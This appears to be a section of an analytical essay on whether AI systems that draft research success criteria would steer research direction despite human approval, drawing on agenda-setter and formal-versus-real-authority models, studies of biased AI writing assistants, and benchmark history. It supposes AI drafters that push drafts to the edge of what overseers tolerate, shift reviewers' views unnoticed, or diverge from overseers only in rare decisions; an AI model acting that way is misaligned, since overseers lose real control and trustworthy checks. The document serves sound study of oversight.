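AI could write better criteria than people and still benefit from their help. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare criteria that AI writes alone with criteria that AI drafts and experts revise, rather than with criteria that people write alone. They could randomly assign several hundred briefs to the two methods and have the same agents do all the research. Judges who hadn't seen the criteria would later decide from real use whether each project had achieved its aim.

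If experts' revisions made no worthwhile difference, human drafting would no longer add anything for that kind of research. A small study couldn't establish this, because it could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose 70% of projects achieve their aim with or without the revisions. A study would need about 260 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of ten percentage points, and more than 1,000 to rule out one of five. It would also have to include kinds of research with no earlier criteria, because AI has the fewest examples to learn from there.

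A similar study of how well AI chooses questions would take longer. A funder could pay for equal numbers of projects chosen by AI alone and by AI with expert help. Several years later, it could ask people which results they were most glad to have, without telling them who chose each project. Expert help might still improve the choice of questions long after it had stopped improving the tests.

A smaller version is already possible for tests. Experts could revise Claude's rubrics for Replica's 242 training tasks. Researchers could then use Falck and colleagues' method to train one copy of Faraday on the original rubrics and another on the revised ones. Other experts could compare the two copies' work without knowing which was which.

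## Whether the one who drafts the criteria sets the direction

Suppose AI comes to draft better criteria than people do, but companies still require a person to approve each draft. Sakana AI's system, whose agents write their own evaluators, is an early step towards that arrangement. The person can refuse any draft, but their influence over where the research goes depends on what happens if they refuse and how much they know about the draft. Each problem has a well-known model, one from the politics of local budgets and one from the economics of firms.

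### Take it or leave it

In the 1970s, 22 US states required local referendums on school taxes or budgets. Typically, officials proposed a budget and residents could only vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled how much power this gives the officials, whom they call the agenda setter. Nobody else can make a proposal, so residents must choose between the officials' budget and the fallback that takes effect if they vote no.

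The sycophancy team could be in the same position. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 is a chatbot that gives way to every objection and 10 is one that never does. The team's ideal is 4, and the AI that drafts the criteria leans towards 8. The team prefers whichever option is closer to 4, and accepts the draft if there is a tie.

If rejecting the draft leaves the team with its old chatbot at 0, it will accept a criterion that produces an 8, because 0 and 8 are equally far from 4. If the fallback is 2, the most the drafter can get is 6. In general, for a team with ideal *p* and a fallback *q* below it,

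highest acceptable draft = 2*p* − *q*

The drafter of a proposal gets more when the outcome of rejecting it is worse. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, Congress was considering zero-base budgeting, which would have reviewed federal programmes from zero every five years to cut waste. They suggested that it could instead increase spending on programmes that nobody wanted to lose, because agencies could present their budgets as the only alternative to having no programme. A research team that starts each project without its own criterion is in a similarly weak position. Even a mediocre criterion kept in reserve would help.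 In the example, raising the fallback from 0 to 2 improves the result from 8 to 6, although the team never uses the fallback.

### Amendments, rival drafts and second requests

The drafter loses most of this power if the team can edit the draft. If editing takes no effort, the team changes any draft to 4. If editing takes as much effort as the team would make to move the chatbot one point closer to its ideal, the drafter can get 5 but no more. Adding a rival drafter who leans the other way can be even better for the team. If both drafters want to win, each has an incentive to offer a draft slightly closer to 4 than the other's, until both offer 4.

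| Rejecting the draft leaves | Team can only accept or reject | Team can edit at a cost of one point | Rival drafter has an ideal of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A rival drafter helps much less if its preferences lean the same way. Say one drafter prefers 7, the other prefers 8, and the fallback is 0. The first proposes 7 and wins. The second has no reason to propose less, because it prefers 7 to anything lower. Two drafts from copies of one model, or from models with similar training, may therefore give the team little choice. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the drafter's job would remove all of the drafter's power or only some.

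When a group votes, the order of the votes can also affect the outcome. According to the abstract of *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theory held that agenda setters have near-dictatorial influence when people vote sincerely, but much less when they vote strategically. That theory considered only one type of agenda. The paper considers every type in common parliamentary use and finds that the agenda then has more influence over strategic voters. A committee that can amend an AI's draft should therefore also control the order in which it considers amendments.

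Romer and Rosenthal's model has a single vote, whereas a team can get another draft from an AI in seconds, which is a big advantage. A team that knows it wants 4 can keep rejecting drafts until it gets 4. But a team that approves the first draft at least as good as its fallback may do no better than the residents in the model. Suppose the fallback is 2 and the AI starts at 8, moving half a point closer to the team's ideal after each rejection. The team rejects 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5, then accepts 6. A drafter who knew the team's preferences would have offered the same number, even though the AI wasn't trying to bargain.

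The drafter's bias also needn't be selfish or even conscious. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending would benefit the community. An AI might favor criteria that are easy to score because training rewarded it on tasks with clear scores. Romer and Rosenthal's model would apply even if the AI didn't want anything, as long as its drafts tend to fall on one side of what the team would have chosen.

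### When the agent knows more than its boss

The team in that model understands every draft perfectly, and its only problem is a lack of alternatives. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which introduced the distinction between formal and real authority, studies a boss who can choose any option but may not know which is best.

In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, which she can raise by working harder. The agent does so with probability *e*. A principal who knows the answer picks her own favourite, worth *B*. Otherwise she approves the agent's favourite, if he has found one. On average it is worth α*B* to her, where α is the congruence between their interests. Without any information, both prefer to do nothing. If her effort costs *E*²/2,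 her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *E*²/2

With *B* = 1 and α = 0.9, this is highest when

*E* = 1 − 0.9*e*

The agent has real authority when he knows the answer and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

| | Agent informed half the time (*e* = 0.5) | Agent nearly always informed (*e* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's best effort, *E* | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Agent's real authority, (1 − *E*)*e* | about 0.23 | about 0.81 |
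| Principal's payoff after the cost of effort | 0.60 | 0.87 |

As the agent improves, the principal rationally stops checking most of his proposals, and his real authority more than triples. Her formal authority hasn't changed, since she can still overrule him. She is also better off, because she saves effort and each approved proposal is worth 90% as much to her as her favourite. If their interests are that close, she would be foolish to insist on more control for its own sake. Heidari and Mohseni would still object if the decision were about which questions matter.

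She would be worse off if she had misjudged the congruence. Suppose she believes it is 0.9, but it is really *a*. Compared with what she could have achieved had she known, she loses

½*e*²(0.9 − *a*)²

If the true figure is 0.5, she loses 0.02 from this mistake with the weaker agent and 0.072 with the stronger one. The loss is 3.6 times as large because she relies on the stronger agent more. Her payoff with the stronger agent is still slightly higher, at 0.54 against 0.51, so a moderate misjudgment isn't a reason to prefer less capable AI.

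A severe conflict of interest could leave the principal worse off than if she had cancelled the whole undertaking. If the agent's favourite project does her harm worth half of *B* on average, so that *a* is −0.5, her payoff with the stronger agent is −0.27. The basic model rules this out by assuming that an informed agent's favourite is never bad for the principal. Aghion and Tirole relax the assumption in a footnote. If one project would cause a loss, and the agent can prove which one it is, the principal can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't that one. She then keeps some control without investigating the projects herself. This resembles the safety case that the "Automation collapse" essay asks for.

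She can also discover her mistake through the few checks she still makes. Over 100 similar decisions, a principal with *E* = 0.145 looks into 14 or 15 herself, and the stronger agent has a proposal in about 14 of them. She should disagree with him once or twice if they prefer the same project 90% of the time, but about seven times if they agree only half the time, which she would probably notice. This method depends on her forming her own view of each project. It also won't reveal an agent whose interests match hers in routine decisions but differ in rare, important ones.

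### Overload, deadlines and approval rates

Aghion and Tirole list overload among several reasons why subordinates gain real authority even when the boss keeps the right to decide. If the principal in the example oversees five equally well-informed agents instead of one, and the burden on her depends on her total effort, her best effort for each falls from 0.145 to 0.029. Each agent's real authority rises from 0.81 to 0.92. AI companies have far more than five agents.

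Urgency is another factor, because a principal who can't easily wait investigates briefly and then approves whatever she has in front of her. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve the document if they get involved only once they receive it. A researcher who first sees a criterion on the day the agents need it is in much the same position.

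One of their arguments for giving up control is weaker when the subordinate is an AI. In their model, the more often a boss overrules her subordinate, the less effort he makes to find good projects. A firm may therefore do better if the boss is too busy to interfere, or if she goes further and gives the subordinate the formal right to decide. Presumably an AI agent doesn't put in less effort when people keep rejecting its drafts, so a company loses less by keeping the right to overrule it. But that right doesn't give the company real authority, because an AI that knows more than its supervisors will still make most of the decisions in practice.

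Counting rejections is a poor way to measure who is in charge. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates don't propose what they know their boss will refuse. In the agenda-setter example, a drafter who knows the team's preferences offers 6 when the fallback is 2, and the team approves it every time. An approval rate of 100% could mean that the drafter serves the team perfectly, that the drafter takes as much as the team will tolerate, or that the team doesn't read the drafts. A better measure would be to ask people for their own criterion before they see the AI's, then check how close the final version is to each.

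### How suggestions change people's minds

Both models assume that the draft doesn't change what the person wants, but experiments on AI writing assistants suggest that it might. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* summarises two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about public issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The participants' own attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after the task, didn't reduce the effect.

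The drafter could become much more powerful if reading a draft changes what the reader wants. Suppose that reading a draft at 8 moves the sycophancy team's ideal from 4 to 5. With a fallback of 2, the highest draft the team will accept rises from 6 to 8, so a one-point shift in its ideal moves the result by two points. Even if the team could edit the draft, it would change it to 5 rather than its original ideal of 4, and believe it had got exactly what it wanted.

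The assistant influenced people more than static text with similar suggestions did. A person who approves a finished draft is mostly reading, so an AI may influence them less than it influences someone who writes a criterion with it. Still, in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants who only read a one-sided AI summary expressed attitudes closer to its position than a control group did. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but it had no greater effect on which policies participants supported. Length may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed, and most success criteria are longer than an autocomplete suggestion.

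Forming an opinion first gives only partial protection against an AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias. They changed their own answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3% where it matched. Working with this AI increased participants' own bias, although changing one's mind is reasonable when the adviser who disagrees is better informed.

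*Reactive Writers* (2026) comes closest to the case of someone drafting a criterion. It found that AI suggestions appeared while people were still forming their ideas, anchored their thinking and affected what seemed natural to write next. The paper compares this to agenda-setting, in which news organisations influence which issues people consider important. It acknowledges that its findings aren't strictly causal. A draft criterion could have the same effect. If it defines sycophancy as giving way under pressure, the team might debate whether the threshold should be 93% or 95% and never ask whether the chatbot should praise bad poems.

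None of these studies involved scientists approving criteria in their own field. Most tested opinions on public issues or quick impressions of faces, and the effect of the search summaries depended on how familiar people were with the issue. Experts may therefore be harder to sway on questions they have thought about for years. They are probably easier to sway when an AI drafts criteria for a new kind of research, because they don't yet have a settled view.

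### What AI drafts lean towards

An AI's drafts would have little effect on the overall direction of research if they were scattered evenly around what people want, however often people approved them. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a consistent lean in AI-generated research ideas. They gave five types of AI research system small sets of related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. They then used a text model to represent each idea as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

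Within a research area, the average distance between two AI ideas was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers the AI had started from, at an average distance of 0.322, than were later human papers that cited those same papers, at 0.410. All the systems had instructions to be original, including one that asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", so such instructions evidently don't remove a drafter's tendency to stay close to familiar ideas.

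Even when ideas in the same area came from different models, they were 0.570 apart on average, closer together than human papers. If success criteria follow the same pattern, asking a second AI company's model for a rival draft would help only a little.

The comparison favored the human papers. Their authors could draw on years of experience, while each agent started from five papers, although most could search for more. AI systems also tend to write alike, which might make different ideas look more similar to a text model. Four of the five language models were fairly small, with openly available weights. The exception, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas, so model size alone doesn't explain the result.

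### AI tools and the narrowing of science

Researchers can end up following AI's strengths even when people choose every question and write every criterion. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which papers had used AI, mostly machine learning that predates chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it came to lead projects 1.37 years earlier.

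As a group, however, AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues took equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI, represented each paper as a point, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest point. That distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers crowded around popular results without building on one another's work.

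The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. The study also can't fully establish cause, since scientists who work on popular, data-rich problems may be more likely to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues think the availability of data is a major reason for the pattern. They found almost no relation between where scientists adopted AI and how popular, well cited or well funded a topic already was.

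*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls this "technology-push", meaning that researchers choose problems to suit a powerful tool rather than the reverse. Technology-push gives a scientist a personal reason to pick the narrower question, because careers already reward that choice even if no drafter writes it into the criteria.

AI can also broaden research when it supplies data that scientists lacked. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Basic research on proteins without a previously known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein have not found a similar shift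 in early drug development, though they say it may come later.

The two studies are consistent if researchers choose problems where data is available. AI tools that need a lot of existing data attract them to well-studied problems, while a tool that supplies missing data attracts them to neglected ones. The direction of research then depends partly on which tools people choose to build. A funder could broaden research, for example, by paying for measurements in fields with too little data for AI to be useful.

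### How benchmarks steered machine learning

The best historical evidence that criteria can steer a whole field comes from AI research. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct the field's history from interviews, archives and publication data. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, US government funders gave AI researchers large grants with little supervision. Researchers pursued many theories of how a machine might think, but rival camps couldn't agree on what counted as progress. When results disappointed, funders withdrew their support in what became known as an AI winter.

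Government funders then introduced benchmarking, asking researchers to compete on example datasets for tasks of military or commercial interest and to measure progress by predictive accuracy. This made it easy to see who was ahead and gave newcomers a clear way to contribute, but it left out other things scientists value, such as explaining why a method works. Statistical methods did well under the new rules and gradually displaced approaches based on hand-written symbols and logic. From 2012, deep learning took over because it gained the most from large datasets and faster computers, and big technology companies began to replace the government as the main outside influence on the field.

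Koch and Peterson conclude that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because researchers gave up control of their agenda. They think this also left the field with a "monoculture" of ever-larger models that are hard to explain and use a great deal of electricity. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is more positive, calling the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". The two accounts differ on how good the outcome was, but both attribute much of it to the criteria.

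The funders in this history influenced the field's direction without choosing where it ended up. In the 1980s they asked for accuracy, and none of them wrote a criterion that asked for deep learning, which few people then favoured but which turned out to be the best way to get it. Whoever drafts a criterion may therefore greatly influence research without being able to predict where it will lead. Better computers also helped deep learning a great deal, so it is unclear from this history how much of the change was due to the benchmarks.

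A few drafters can influence the work of many researchers. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined how machine learning researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, close to the 0.63 for income inequality in South Africa, the most unequal country in their comparison. The most popular datasets came from a few elite institutions. Most papers in most areas also used datasets created for a different task, so many researchers were working towards a measure designed for another problem.

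Control over a benchmark also continues after it is written. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the organisation in charge of a benchmark decides what it measures, how to weight the parts, how hard to make it and when to retire it. Most organisations behind the leading AI evaluations have some tie to the companies they evaluate, through jobs, funding or access to models. A company whose AI drafts and maintains its research criteria would combine the roles of evaluator and evaluated even more closely.

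### Abandoning bad measures

Criteria don't bind a field forever, because researchers can criticise and replace them. Machine learning researchers now discourage the use of a well-known 1978 dataset of Boston house prices. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), it remains public so that people can reproduce old results and study social bias. Koch and colleagues mention that researchers introduced Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, because they had overused MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found it too easy. Cardiologists rejected suppressing extra heartbeats as a goal after a trial showed that the drugs that did so were killing patients.

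This kind of correction can be slow. In 1992 the editor of a leading journal complained that researchers were measuring accuracy on a standard collection of datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) repeated the complaint. Of the 148 papers it examined from a major 2011 conference, 37% used the same collection, and 23% used no data other than that collection and artificial data.

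Some replacements also leave the direction of research unchanged. Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, but it still scores models on putting small pictures into the right category. The cardiologists made a more fundamental change, and they needed an outcome that didn't depend on the old measure. They used the number of patients who died. Researchers might have no such independent evidence if their AI drafts both the criterion and the test of it.

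### Funders, users and the law

Drafters also work within goals that other people set. An AI can write a good test for sycophancy, but it doesn't decide whether work on sycophancy gets any of this month's computing budget. Users can influence the direction too. OpenAI approved a flattering version of GPT-4o for release, then withdrew it after users complained. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists regulators, operators, decision-makers and journalists among the people who rely on AI benchmarks, each for different purposes. Some of them are likely to object to a criterion that satisfies only its drafter.

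These outside goals are usually broad, which leaves the drafter a lot of room. The US government asked for measurable progress on useful tasks, and many different datasets would have met that request. A company that asks for a less sycophantic chatbot has ruled out a 0 on the team's scale but hasn't chosen between a 4 and an 8. Outsiders also notice some differences more easily than others. Users complained about GPT-4o because they could see the flattery in its answers, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a company had studied the wrong safety problem.

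The law can also affect the drafter's power by determining the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the fallback usually comes from a legal rule that the setter doesn't control. Oregon, for example, let a school district collect, without a vote, an amount based on its finances in 1916. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a lower allowance will have higher budgets, because voters there have more to lose by rejecting the proposed budget.

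A law requiring a person to approve every success criterion could therefore backfire. If a company had to stop a valuable project whenever its staff rejected a draft, the staff would be under pressure to approve almost anything. They would find it easier to refuse if the law let the project continue under an earlier criterion that people had written and tested.
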